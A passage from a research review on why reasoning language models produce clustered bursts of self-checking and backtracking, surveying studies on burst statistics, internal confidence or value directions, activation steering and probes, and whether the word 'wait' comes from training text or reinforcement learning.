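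That makes accidental cues plausible but doesn't identify the cue in the capital-city questions. In the published examples, the base-7 question asks the model to think step by step and the question about Greece doesn't, so some of the difference may come from the wording. The distilled models are also small, and larger ones may choose better.

Larger models do seem to respond to how hard a question is. In *When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) filled in the thinking block themselves with "Okay, I think I have finished thinking", closed it, and asked for the final answer immediately. They sorted the responses by whether the model answered directly or resumed thinking by checking itself, backtracking or exploring alternatives. This measure is much closer to self-checking than Lei and colleagues' count, which included any inference. The table gives the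 share of responses in which the model resumed thinking. GSM8K is a set of primary-school word problems.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 26% | 76% | 93% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2% | 17% | 60% |
| Qwen 14B distilled from R1 | 6% | 51% | 87% |

All three models resumed far more often on harder problems. Long and colleagues, however, found that reflection takes up a larger share of traces on the easier MATH500 than on the AIME. The two results are compatible if difficulty mainly affects whether a model starts checking, and has less effect on the share of a long trace that checking takes up.

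On the 30 GSM8K questions where Qwen3-32B resumed, its responses were still much shorter than when it thought normally, averaging 735 tokens instead of 4,104, and its accuracy was the same.

Zhu and colleagues also measured each model's perplexity on the inserted sentence, which is higher when the sentence is less predictable to the model. If the model gives the N tokens of a sentence the probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A model that gave every token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. On questions where the model then resumed thinking, perplexity was higher by 42% for Qwen3-32B, 22% for QwQ-32B and 19% for the distilled model. The difference was statistically significant in five of six comparisons within GSM8K and MATH500.

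This is fairly direct evidence that something tips a model towards long reasoning before it writes any of its answer, when it has only the prompt and a sentence stating that the thinking is over.

The trigger for a long burst is less clear. Zhu and colleagues interpret high perplexity as uncertainty about whether the question can be resolved without more reasoning. But a model that had only learned that such questions come with long traces would also assign high perplexity to an early "I have finished thinking". The label also covers the whole response, so in some cases the model may have started on a direct answer, made a mistake, and only then begun to check.

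The team tried to intervene through attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens as it computes the next one. Just before responses in which it resumed, QwQ-32B put 14.8% of its attention on the question, compared with 11.9% before direct answers, and the other two models showed a similar increase. Blocking attention to the question while the model wrote turned 14–26% of the resumed responses into direct answers on GSM8K, but only 4–7% on MATH500 and none on the AIME. Of QwQ-32B's 47 converted GSM8K answers, 16 were correct. A model that can't attend to the question will probably do badly anyway, so these errors don't show that it needed the checking.

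### An exact definition of a burst

Checks and revisions bunch together in long traces, and the remaining question is why. Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, generated 6,000 traces with Qwen3-8B in think mode, 100 for each of the 60 problems in the 2024 and 2025 AIME. They treated each line as a step. The same model, in no-think mode, labelled each line as continuing, stalling, backtracking or finishing, and gave a confidence for each label. A line's severity score is the confidence, from 0 to 100, that it backtracks.

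In this work, "backtracking" includes redoing a derivation or revisiting an assumption, even if the first result turns out to be right. Common words in the descriptions of lines that scored between 40 and 50 include "verify", "calculation" and "check". The events are therefore closer to reflection in general than to backtracking in the narrow sense.

A line counts as an event if its score reaches a chosen threshold. Rezazadeh and Davoodi mostly use middle thresholds of 20, 30 and 40, because a threshold of 10 includes a lot of ordinary checking and one of 70 leaves very few events. They record each event's depth, the number of words of reasoning before it. Two consecutive events belong to the same burst if their depths differ by at most 500 words. An event with no neighbour that close forms its own burst, so the interesting bursts have at least two events.

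In an invented trace, events occur at depths of 2,100, 2,300, 2,750, 5,200, 9,000 and 9,400 words. The gaps between them are 200, 450, 2,450, 3,800 and 400 words. The two gaps above 500 words split the events into three bursts: the first three events, the one at 5,200, and the last two. The first burst spans 650 words but still counts as one burst, because the 500-word limit applies only to gaps between neighbouring events.

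Four statistics then summarise the trace. In the formulas, n is the number of events, J is the number of bursts, and m is the number of events in a burst.

| Statistic | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-event bursts | number of bursts with m ≥ 2 | 2 |
| Share of events inside multi-event bursts | (sum of m over bursts with m ≥ 2) / n | 5/6, or 83% |
| Events per burst | n / J | 6/3 = 2 |
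| Largest burst | highest m | 3 |

A burst from the 2024 AIME traces shows what the scores measure. Qwen3-8B is looking for a number of the form 2 + 17t whose fourth power plus one is divisible by 17². It reaches an equation with −16 on one side and concludes that there is no solution. In the next line, it notes that this contradicts Hensel's lemma, which guarantees one. It then writes "Wait, wait, maybe my error is in the initial steps", and in the following line attributes the error to its expansion of the fourth power. These four lines score 60, 60, 70 and 60.

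The number was indeed wrong. It should have been −17, but the model had apparently dropped the 1 from 2⁴ + 1. Even after the burst, the trace ended with 134 instead of the correct answer, 110.

### Bursts in correct and wrong traces

Wrong traces contain far more multi-event bursts than correct ones. The ranges below cover the three thresholds of the middle level.

| | Correct, 2024 | Wrong, 2024 | Correct, 2025 | Wrong, 2025 |
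|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-event bursts per trace | 1.8–1.9 | 4.7–4.8 | 2.1–2.3 | 4.4–4.5 |
| Share of events inside them | 70–73% | 92–93% | 76–79% | 91–92% |
| Median length in words | 5,752 | 14,898 | 6,385 | 14,627 |
| Share of lines that are events, last twentieth of trace | 4–5% | 21–25% | 3% | 13–15% |

Wrong traces have more bursts than correct ones mostly because they are longer. On the 2024 problems, dividing the median length by the average number of multi-event bursts gives about 3,000 words per burst for both correct and wrong traces. This is only a rough check, because it mixes a median with an average and very frequent events merge into a single long burst.

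The end of the trace is a better comparison. Rezazadeh and Davoodi divided each trace into twenty equal parts and measured the share of lines in each part that were events. In the last part, this share was about four or five times as high in wrong traces as in correct ones. Length can't directly explain that difference. It probably arises because the model has usually reached an answer by then in correct traces and is writing it up, while in many wrong ones it is still searching.

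Wrong traces also come disproportionately from the hardest problems, so comparing all correct traces with all wrong ones partly compares easy problems with hard ones. Some of the extra bursts may reflect a problem's difficulty more than a specific mistake.

Early reconsideration is not a bad sign. At least one reconsideration scored at the middle level in 93–96% of correct traces and in nearly all wrong ones. The first typically came after about 2,000 words in correct traces from 2024 and after about 3,000 in wrong ones. Relative to the length of the trace, however, it came later in correct traces, typically about a third of the way through, compared with a fifth in wrong ones.

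The pattern holds beyond Qwen3-8B and the AIME. Rezazadeh and Davoodi repeated the count with Qwen3.5-9B and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, added GPQA and a set of olympiad problems, and also tried gaps of 250 and 1,000 words. Wrong traces had more multi-event bursts in all 72 comparisons.

The size of the difference varied a lot. Qwen3-8B averaged 0.8 multi-event bursts in correct GPQA traces and 1.1 in wrong ones. Each model labelled its own traces, and no human checked the severity scores, so absolute numbers from different models aren't comparable.

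### Whether the events really cluster

Some bursts would appear even if reconsiderations fell at random. A typical trace from the 2024 problems has about 22 words per line, so 500 words cover about 22 lines. If each line had an independent 5% chance of being an event, about 90% of events would have another within 500 words before or after. This is close to the share of events that fall in multi-event bursts in wrong traces, and above the share in correct ones. The burst statistics alone therefore don't show that one check makes another more likely.

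Rezazadeh and Davoodi's statistical models give some evidence that the grouping matters. Burst statistics from the first 5,000 words of a trace helped predict whether it would end up wrong, even when the prediction already used simpler measures of how much the model had backtracked. The improvement was far larger than chance would produce, but it didn't help much in practice. A rule that discarded traces using only the rate of events left a slightly more accurate set at that depth than one that also used bursts.

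*Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, provides more direct evidence. It defines backtracking as revising an intermediate step and finds it in only 3–10% of the chunks of a trace, roughly in line with the small shares that Li and colleagues found. It also finds that backtracking is highly autocorrelated, meaning that chunks with backtracking cluster together more than they would if they were scattered at random.

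Autocorrelation has several possible causes. The model may enter an internal state that lasts for a while and makes revision more likely. The text itself may keep the burst going, because a "wait" in the trace makes another check a natural continuation. Or one part of the problem may be harder than the rest, so the model keeps returning to it.

The study then tried to predict backtracking, both from surface features of the text and from probes on the model's activations. Surface features reached an area under the curve (AUC) of up to 0.80, which means that a randomly chosen backtracking chunk scored higher than a randomly chosen other chunk 80% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5. The probes did better, both at recognising backtracking as it happened and at predicting that it would begin in the next step. At best, they detected 47% of the upcoming cases, with false alarms on 5% of the other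 steps.

*Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features* concludes that backtracking reflects a structured internal regime, not just superficial wording. The results show that activations can be used to predict when a revision will begin. But activations also encode the preceding text in much more detail than a list of surface features can, so the probes may partly be detecting the same cues in more detail.

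The prediction is also far from complete. If backtracking began at 5% of steps, a probe with these error rates would raise about 72 alarms in 1,000 steps, and only about 24 of them would be correct. Some of the uncertainty is probably unavoidable because sampling is random, so even a perfect reading of the activations would give only the probability of a "wait".

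## The view that the model senses its path is failing

Fairly strong evidence supports the view that bursts of self-checking begin when a model's internal estimate of success drops. Researchers have seen something like this estimate fall around the moment a model starts to backtrack. They have also made models backtrack more often by lowering it and less often by raising it.

### Building the value axis

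In reinforcement learning, the value of a situation is the reward expected from that point on. Jiang and colleagues looked for something similar in Qwen3-8B, using a guessing game. The player has to rewrite a paragraph to meet a hidden criterion, such as including a dash or mentioning a musical instrument. The user replies +1 if the new paragraph meets the criterion and −1 if it doesn't. After a success or five failed attempts, the player gets another paragraph with the same criterion.

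Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 300 games for the experiment, because real games played by Qwen3-8B would have been too noisy. In each one, the player guesses wrongly at first, discovers the criterion between the second and sixth paragraphs, and meets it on the first attempt from then on. The researchers then ran Qwen3-8B on the finished games and recorded its activations.

They used the first paragraph after the discovery. In their example the criterion is a dash, and the player writes "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." Before the dash, the player hasn't yet done what earns the reward, and after it the reward is certain. For each game, the researchers averaged the activations over the tokens after the dash and subtracted the average over the tokens before it. The value axis is the mean of these differences:

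v = (1/C) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)

Here C is the number of games, aᵢ is the average activation after the criterion is met in game i, and bᵢ is the average activation before it is met. The paragraph's topic changes from game to game, so it largely cancels out, leaving whatever consistently changes at the moment of success.

To measure value in another piece of text, the researchers take the cosine between each token's activations and the axis, and average it over the n tokens:

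val = (1/n) Σ cos(hₜ, v)

The cosine is 1 if a token's activations hₜ point the same way as the axis, 0 if they are at right angles to it, and −1 if they point the opposite way. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) after the dash and (1, 2) before it. The axis would be the difference, (2, −1). A token at (3, 1) would have a cosine of 0.71 and a token at (1, 2) a cosine of 0, so a text made of those two tokens would score the average, about 0.35. This score is the text's projection on the axis.

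The axis also works for 25 criteria that weren't used to build it, separating the tokens before success from those after it with an AUC above 0.95 in layers 21 and 22. But the tokens after success always come later in the paragraph, so the axis could partly encode position. Tests on unrelated tasks are more convincing.

### The projection around a "wait"

After Qwen3-8B had answered 455 AIME questions, Jiang and colleagues appended "Do you think your answer is correct?" to each solution. The projection was higher on "yes" than on "no". When they asked whether the answer was incorrect, it was higher on "no", so the axis doesn't simply represent agreement. The projection over the ten tokens before the reply also separated confident from unconfident cases, with an AUC above 0.75.

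They then generated ten solutions to each question and marked a solution as backtracking if it contained any of 13 phrases, such as "wait", "hmm" or "I made a mistake". Backtracking solutions had lower projections than the others, even when compared at the same depth. The projection also dropped sharply around the phrase. Jiang and colleagues say in one place that the drop comes right before the backtracking and in another that it comes at the backtracking. The timing matters because a drop that started only with the word "wait" could be a result of writing it.

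This is the main observation supporting the view, but a word list can't separate real corrections from routine checks, so the observation links the drop only to reflection in general.

The solutions also aren't much like the long traces in which bursts occur. Only 35% of the 4,550 contained any of the phrases, and fewer than half were longer than 2,500 tokens. In think mode, the same model's AIME traces are far longer, and nearly all contain a reconsideration. Thinking was probably off, in which case the result applies to an occasional "wait" in a shorter answer. We don't know whether the projection stays low throughout a long burst.

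The axis also seems to respond partly to how tidy or ordinary the text looks, not only to the chance of success. Jiang and colleagues compared the projections for 225 correct Python programs with those for damaged versions, and the correct programs usually scored higher. However, replacing variable names with single letters lowered the projection more consistently than real bugs or syntax errors did, even though a program with one-letter names works just as well. Several of the words the axis makes more likely are encouraging, such as the Chinese for "bonus points", but the top two mean "other issues" and "omission".

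Training can shift the projection for reasons unrelated to success. The researchers trained 50 copies of the model to pick one preferred word, such as "accordion", from a short list. The preferred word then had the highest projection of the options in 36% of trials, up from 21%. When copies had to use their preferred word in the names of functions and variables, they wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as if they were more confident in their code. So if the axis is an estimate of success, irrelevant things can bias it, and a drop in the projection needn't mean anything has gone wrong.

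### Pushing models towards low and high value

To steer the model, Jiang and colleagues added a multiple of the axis to the activations at layer 21 for every token:

h → h + αu

Here u is the axis scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength and direction of the steering. More of the AIME solutions contained a backtracking phrase when α was negative, and fewer did when it was positive. The model's stated confidence also changed in the expected direction. On programming problems, steering towards low value produced long solutions with rambling comments, while steering towards high value removed the comments and type hints.

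*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* found a similar effect to *The Value Axis* using a different method. It rewarded and punished models in a maze and extracted a direction for each outcome. Steering with the punishment direction induced what the paper calls "pathological backtracking", along with uncertainty, refusals and negative self-reports. The direction had the same effects in models never trained on the maze, and the results held across several model families. It is reassuring that two unrelated games lead to similar directions. But because this direction also produces refusals, its meaning is closer to "things are going badly" than to "the last step was wrong".

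Cheng and colleagues largely answer the objection that the link between value and backtracking rests on one model with 8 billion parameters. They studied three 32-billion-parameter models (Olmo 3 Think, Qwen3 and a Qwen model distilled from R1) at the points where a model proposes an answer and could plausibly stop. The next word is a backtracking word such as "wait" or "but" at least half the time after a proposal in the middle of a trace, but about 2% of the time or less after the final proposal.

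Steering towards high confidence at these points lowered the probability of a backtracking word by 22 to 34 percentage points, and steering towards low confidence raised it by 36 to 42 points. When Cheng and colleagues kept steering after a mid-trace proposal, high confidence shortened the rest of the response by about 1,300 tokens on average, and low confidence lengthened it by about 2,500.

The researchers had built the confidence direction from the models' stated confidence, without any examples of backtracking. For comparison, they built a stopping direction from the difference between proposals where the model stopped and proposals where it carried on. The stopping direction steered backtracking about as well but barely changed stated confidence, and the two directions are almost at right angles. Olmo's confidence direction is associated with words like "flawless" and "questionable",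 and its stopping direction with words like "however" and "but". The confidence direction is therefore unlikely to work simply by making the word "wait" more probable. It seems to act at an earlier stage, on something that helps determine whether the model carries on.

### Reading correctness from activations

A sense of failure would be of little use to a model that had no information about whether its answers were right. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested for this information in QwQ-32B and five models distilled from R1. They split each trace at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", then merged pieces so that each contained an intermediate answer. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to label each answer correct or incorrect, and trained probes to predict the label from the model's activations at the end of the piece.

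The probes generally reached an AUC above 0.7, and above 0.9 for the 32-billion-parameter distilled model on the AIME. Their probabilities were mostly well calibrated, so when a probe gave answers an 80% chance of being correct, roughly 80% of them were. On one model, the researchers also tried to predict correctness before the answer appeared. They reached 79% accuracy at best, and about 65% when the model was a tenth of the way through the piece. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model, did much worse than one on its distilled counterpart, so training on long traces may strengthen the signal.

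The signal may be less general than the value axis suggests. A probe trained on primary-school mathematics for the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model worked well on harder mathematics, but its AUC on logic puzzles was only 0.56, barely better than guessing.

A more awkward fact for the view is that models can keep checking even when they have information that their answer is right. Almost every intermediate answer that Zhang and colleagues examined was followed by more checking or another approach, because they split the traces at words like "wait", but most of those answers were correct. Stopping a model once the probe's confidence was high enough saved up to 24% of tokens without reducing accuracy. A defender of the view could reply that the model requires very high confidence before it stops, and the probes can't rule that out. But then a burst of checking could begin without any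 drop in confidence, as long as confidence was still too low for the model to stop.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained probes to predict whether a whole solution would end in a wrong answer. The AUC was about 0.95 for the ordinary model Qwen2.5-3B and 0.85 for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. At the first step, it was already 0.79 and 0.69. A classifier that used only the words of Qwen2.5-3B's first step reached 0.59, and the researchers conclude that the model internally detects errors that don't show in its text. That conclusion is too strong because the classifier relies on word frequencies and can't follow the mathematics, so it may well miss clues in the text.

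The probe could also predict wrong answers by recognising hard problems. To test this, Yuan and colleagues compared correct and wrong solutions to the same problem. The wrong solutions had higher error scores in most of the ordinary models, but not in the distilled model, the only reasoning model in the study. In that model, the probe may have mostly measured problem difficulty, although only 14 problems had both kinds of solution.

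Yuan and colleagues also tried to use the signal to correct answers in two ordinary models. Steering against the error direction improved accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and copying activations from correct solutions into new ones often made the output incoherent. They call the signal diagnostic rather than causal. But they measured accuracy, not whether the model started to check, so their results don't rule out a signal that triggers fruitless checking.

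A model's stated confidence can differ greatly from what a probe can read. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, had four ordinary models state their confidence after every step. At the first wrong step, their average stated confidence was still between 95% and 99.9%. The models corrected themselves more often when Theron replaced the stated figure with 10% than when it was 95%. Written doubt can therefore prompt a correction, but these models rarely expressed doubt when they made an error.

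In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied the largest models in this literature, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, without steering them. They trained probes to predict a model's final multiple-choice answer from an unfinished trace, and tracked how the prediction changed as the trace went on. Backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the prediction shifted by a large amount. This links revision to real uncertainty in models far larger than 8 billion parameters. However, the results were inconsistent on whether the revisions and the shifts happened at the same time, and hard questions could easily produce more of both.

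### A direction the base model already has

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied what happens shortly before a model backtracks. They used GPT-4o to mark the backtracking in 300 traces from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1. The researchers averaged the model's activations from about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually around the start of the previous sentence, and subtracted the overall average. They then ran the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, over the same traces and calculated the same difference from its activations.

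The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" far more often, with about the same effect as adding the reasoning model's own direction. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues call this "weird" in a post about the work. They propose that the base model already represents some concept, and that fine-tuning on reasoning traces teaches the model to backtrack in response to it.

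If the concept were uncertainty, that would fit the view very well, but Ward and colleagues couldn't establish what it is. The direction doesn't directly raise the probability of "wait" or "but", so it probably stands for something more abstract. They also found that it is present almost everywhere in a trace, including places where no backtracking follows, and that the model sometimes backtracks without it. They suggest it is one of several cues that work together.

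Adding random noise to the activations also made the model write "wait" more often, though the increase was smaller than with the backtracking direction, and the text stayed coherent. Perhaps the model responds to any disturbance by checking. Either way, an increase in "wait" under steering is weak evidence about what a direction represents.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, got a different result with a smaller pair of models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and its R1-distilled version. They compared activations at the token just before "wait" with activations at the same tokens, such as full stops, where no reflection followed. The two groups separated clearly in both the base and distilled models, and steering along the difference changed how often each model reflected. The disagreement with Ward and colleagues may come from the different base model or from the position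 of the tokens. Activations immediately before "wait" are likely to encode the coming word itself, whereas those from a sentence earlier are less likely to.

On its own, the base Qwen model reflected in only 0.6% of cases. When the researchers gave it the distilled model's reasoning up to just before a "wait", it reflected in 18.6%. It could have been responding to a problem in the reasoning, or just continuing text in a style where such a word fits.

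### Features active before "wait"

A single direction can blend several things together. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, tried to separate them in the same distilled Llama model. They used a crosscoder, a tool that breaks down the activations of two related models into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at any one time. Theirs had 32,768 features. For each one, they estimated how much the probability of "wait" would change if the feature were switched off:

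m = P(wait) − P(wait with the feature at zero)

A feature makes "wait" more likely if its m is positive and less likely if its m is negative. The researchers kept the 50 features with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest.

The highest-scoring features were mostly active where the model was backtracking or double-checking. Many of them seem to do little except promote the word "Wait", since strengthening them quickly led to output like "WaitWait". The lowest-scoring features were more varied. In a problem about three primes that add up to 100, strengthening individual low-scoring features made the model return to its initial approach, recall loosely related facts, repeat that it didn't know, or wrap up and answer.

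These examples come from one prompt. In a wider test on 100 MATH500 problems, four features lengthened responses by 21–45%, but according to an LLM judge, the intended behaviour appeared much more clearly with some features than with others.

The features for restarting and for expressing uncertainty are among those that make "wait" less likely. This complicates the simple picture that doubt builds up until the model writes "wait". Instead of writing "wait", the model could say that it is unsure, start over, or conclude. Something like a sense of trouble may make every option except concluding more likely, while other features determine which one the model takes. If so, a study that counts only "wait" misses the signal's other effects.

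### Whether models use the signal by themselves

Steering shows only that a direction can cause a burst, which leaves open whether it normally does. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own results, but they also measured their confidence direction without steering. Olmo 3 and Qwen3 were more likely to stop at a proposed answer when the projection onto this direction was higher, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.64. The correlation was zero in the distilled model, but in all three models a higher projection went with a lower probability of a backtracking word.

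Olmo 3 and Qwen3 went through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, whereas the distilled model was only trained to imitate R1's traces. Perhaps reinforcement learning strengthens the link between confidence and stopping, but three models are too few to tell. Models also sometimes stop despite low confidence. In some traces, the model writes that it has spent long enough on the problem and gives the answer it has.

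Removing an existing signal is a better test of whether the model uses it. *Backtracking is Decorative*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, reports such an experiment on several model families, with mathematical and other problems. Removing the internal signal that drives backtracking roughly halved how often the models backtracked, without changing how often they were right. The paper also finds that the decision to change course comes before the model writes "wait" or "actually". This is the best evidence that an internal signal normally contributes to backtracking. Unless the removal was incomplete, though, the signal doesn't explain the remaining backtracking, which is about half of the total.

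*Backtracking is Decorative* maps a four-part circuit in one model. A gate combines the outputs of a sensor and an evaluator, which assesses whether the current trajectory is correct. An actuator then produces the word that begins the change of course. The base model already has the sensor, evaluator and actuator, and reinforcement learning adds only the gate. How the gate combines its inputs depends on the domain, and a preregistered framework correctly predicted the gate's sign in every domain tested.

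The circuit would explain Ward and colleagues' odd result. If their direction feeds into the gate, the base model would have the direction but lack the gate that turns it into backtracking.

*Backtracking is Decorative* reports that the gate is spread across many directions, and that interventions on only a few of them don't recover it. This doesn't fit easily with the success of steering along a single direction. The findings could both hold if the value axis is an input to the gate. Pushing an input can change what the gate does without reproducing the gate, much as holding a match to a thermostat can turn off the heating. Nobody has yet tested whether the value axis and the evaluator are the same.

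The claim that reinforcement learning adds the gate also needs qualifying. The distilled Llama model that Ward and colleagues studied backtracks readily, but it was trained to reason only by imitating R1's traces. If it has the same circuit, a model can acquire the gate through imitation, without reinforcement learning of its own.

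## The view that the burst is a habit learned from training text

A model trained on text full of self-checking should learn to check itself in similar places. If bursts come from this habit, the model can produce them without detecting that its reasoning is failing. The case is strongest for the word "wait", because researchers can track it through a model's training.

### The "aha moment"

The best-known evidence against this view comes from R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning, without any fine-tuning on examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model began to verify its work and explore other approaches during training, and that its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

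During training, the model was solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squared both sides twice, reached a fourth-degree equation, and wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." Then it started again from the original equation. DeepSeek also uses the phrase "aha moment" for a sudden rise in the model's use of "wait". The word was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The combined count of the ten words DeepSeek classed as reflective rose five- to sevenfold over the run.

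Some of the spike in "wait"s may come from a higher length limit introduced around the same time. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both response length and accuracy jumped.

The combined count has a similar problem, because DeepSeek didn't adjust it for length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that R1-Zero's correct responses to 500 mathematics problems were about eight times as long as the base model's. If responses grew that much on the problems DeepSeek used, the ten words made up no larger a share of the text than before. Length is less likely to explain the rise in "wait", which was almost absent at first.

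### Base models that already reflected

Liu and colleagues' main reply was that the starting model already reflected. They ran DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek trained to make R1-Zero, on the same 500 problems and found a fair amount of self-reflection. In a response about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

Liu and colleagues counted a problem as showing reflection if at least one of eight responses did, and they combined a list of phrases with GPT-4o-mini's judgment to reduce false matches. They left "wait" off the list because it produced too many false matches. Nearly all the other base models they tested also reflected, but in different words. Qwen2.5 models often wrote "double-check" and "recheck", while Llama models tended to write "think again". They suspect that these differences come from the pretraining data, as the habit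 view would predict.

DeepSeek says it trained V3-Base only on web pages and e-books, without deliberately adding text written by models. But by its account, some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI models, and the mathematics and code included a lot of worked reasoning. R1-Zero therefore didn't have to learn from scratch what written reasoning looks like.

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested for self-correction during pretraining by giving partly trained models a line of reasoning that led to a wrong answer, followed by "Wait,". The models could then acknowledge the error and correct it. Because the experimenters supplied the word, the result shows that a model can respond to "wait" before it has any tendency to write it. Without such a prompt, base models may reflect very rarely, as Zhu and colleagues found with Qwen2.5-1.5B.

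Other early reports favoured DeepSeek's interpretation. *Logic-RL* (2025) reports that a model began to write sentences like "I am not entirely sure; let's re-check this step", and that this hesitation was absent in pretraining. *SRPO* (2025) reports that reflection and backtracking gradually became more common during reinforcement learning. However, it measured this by counting responses that contained any phrase from a list including "but" and "maybe", and longer responses are more likely to contain one. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) found that different base models developed in different ways under this kind of training, which may be why the early reports disagree.

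### Where "wait" comes from

Kou and colleagues avoided much of this dispute by counting one word, "wait", in the output of 120 models. They treated the word as absent if it appeared less than once per 20,000 tokens. Their main sample is 18 zero-RL runs that started from nine base models in which the word was absent. Accuracy on MATH500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points across these runs, yet "wait" stayed below the threshold in 17 of them. Other openers such as "hmm" and "hold on" didn't take its place.

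Fine-tuning on reasoning traces had the opposite effect. Of 14 models whose base models didn't use "wait", 13 began using it. The exception is the Nemotron model that opens its sentences with "but" and "perhaps". Kou and colleagues take this as a sign that a student model learns its words from the traces it is trained on. But R1, which wrote those traces, is known for writing "wait", so it isn't clear why this student didn't pick it up.

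The clearest comparison is between models that share a base, Qwen2.5-32B.

| Model | Training after the base | MATH500 accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 35.8% | Under 0.01 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning only | 91.4% | Under 0.01 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on R1's traces | 89.5% | 3.25 |
| QwQ-32B | Fine-tuning on traces, then reinforcement learning | 89.6% | 4.42 |

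The three trained models are about equally accurate, but only the two that learned from traces regularly write "wait". The third, Open-Reasoner-Zero, wrote it four times in almost 2.4 million tokens.

OLMo 3 began to use "wait" often when it trained on the thinking traces in its mid-training data. The word's frequency rose from 0.04 per 1,000 tokens at the end of pretraining to 4.03 after mid-training, and 88.6% of the occurrences were already in its usual position at the start of a sentence. Some other recent base models, including MiMo-7B-Base and all four Qwen3.5 bases that Kou and colleagues tested, also write "wait" regularly. A rise in the word during reinforcement learning therefore means little unless the developers also report how often the base model wrote it.

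People partly shaped R1's style. Before R1's first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek had annotators rewrite some of R1-Zero's traces in a natural, conversational style, then used a language model to rewrite more in the same way. The company preferred traces that included reflection and verification, and it wanted them in the first person because users find that more engaging. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that the vivid patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" rather than a humanlike intelligence that the model acquired by itself. Much of the research into self-checking relies on the many models distilled from R1, which learned from text shaped by these choices.

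### The exception

General-Reasoner, trained from Qwen3-4B-Base, is the only zero-RL run that went above the threshold. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly in real self-corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." With the same recipe, the rate for the larger Qwen3-14B-Base reached only 0.04. When Kou and colleagues applied their own recipe to the 4B base, the rate briefly rose to 0.08 and ended at 0.03.

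A similar result from a separate project makes the exception less likely to be a fluke. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen3-4B-Base and tested it on 120 AIME problems. The number of "wait"s per response rose from 0.3 to 5.7, which is roughly 0.09 to 0.9 per 1,000 tokens when divided by the average response lengths. By this measure the base model was already above Kou and colleagues' threshold, so whether it "lacks" the word depends on the problems and settings.

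Kou and colleagues suggest that the word was already latent in this base model. Qwen3's developers raised the share of reasoning and synthetic text in one stage of pretraining, though they don't say whether it included reasoning traces. Experiments with opening words make Kou and colleagues' suggestion more plausible. Zhang and colleagues' trained model almost always began with "Alright", and making the base model begin the same way recovered 35% of the accuracy that reinforcement learning had added. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports a larger effect in the OLMo 3 base model. Starting its response with a paragraph break and "Okay" raised its accuracy on MATH500 from 41.5% to 76.9%, while openings made of random tokens were much less effective.

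A base model can apparently reason in a style it seldom uses when given a suitable first word. Reinforcement learning could have a similar effect by making that first word more likely, and "wait" would then become more common as part of that style.

Still, "latent" is too flexible an explanation. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce tokens that the model sometimes samples, so any word it promotes could be called latent. The explanation would be much stronger if someone found the traces in Qwen3's pretraining data.

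### Multiplying the word and erasing it

Reinforcement learning can make "wait" much more common in a base model that already writes it. In the zero-RL run that the Allen Institute released for OLMo 3, the rate rose from 4.9 per 1,000 tokens to a peak of 17.0 and ended at 12.4. In MiMo's zero-RL run, it rose from 4.95 to 6.62. On one problem that OLMo 3 solved both before and after the run, the base model wrote "wait" 10 times in 2,162 tokens, and the final model wrote it 36 times in 2,764.

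This depends on the training recipe. Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo 3 base for 400 steps without a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting away from its starting point. The word's rate fell to 0.81 times the base model's, whereas it had risen to 1.58 times at the same step of the released run. Adding a small penalty gave an unclear result. In OLMo 3 Think, where reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning, the word became only slightly more common.

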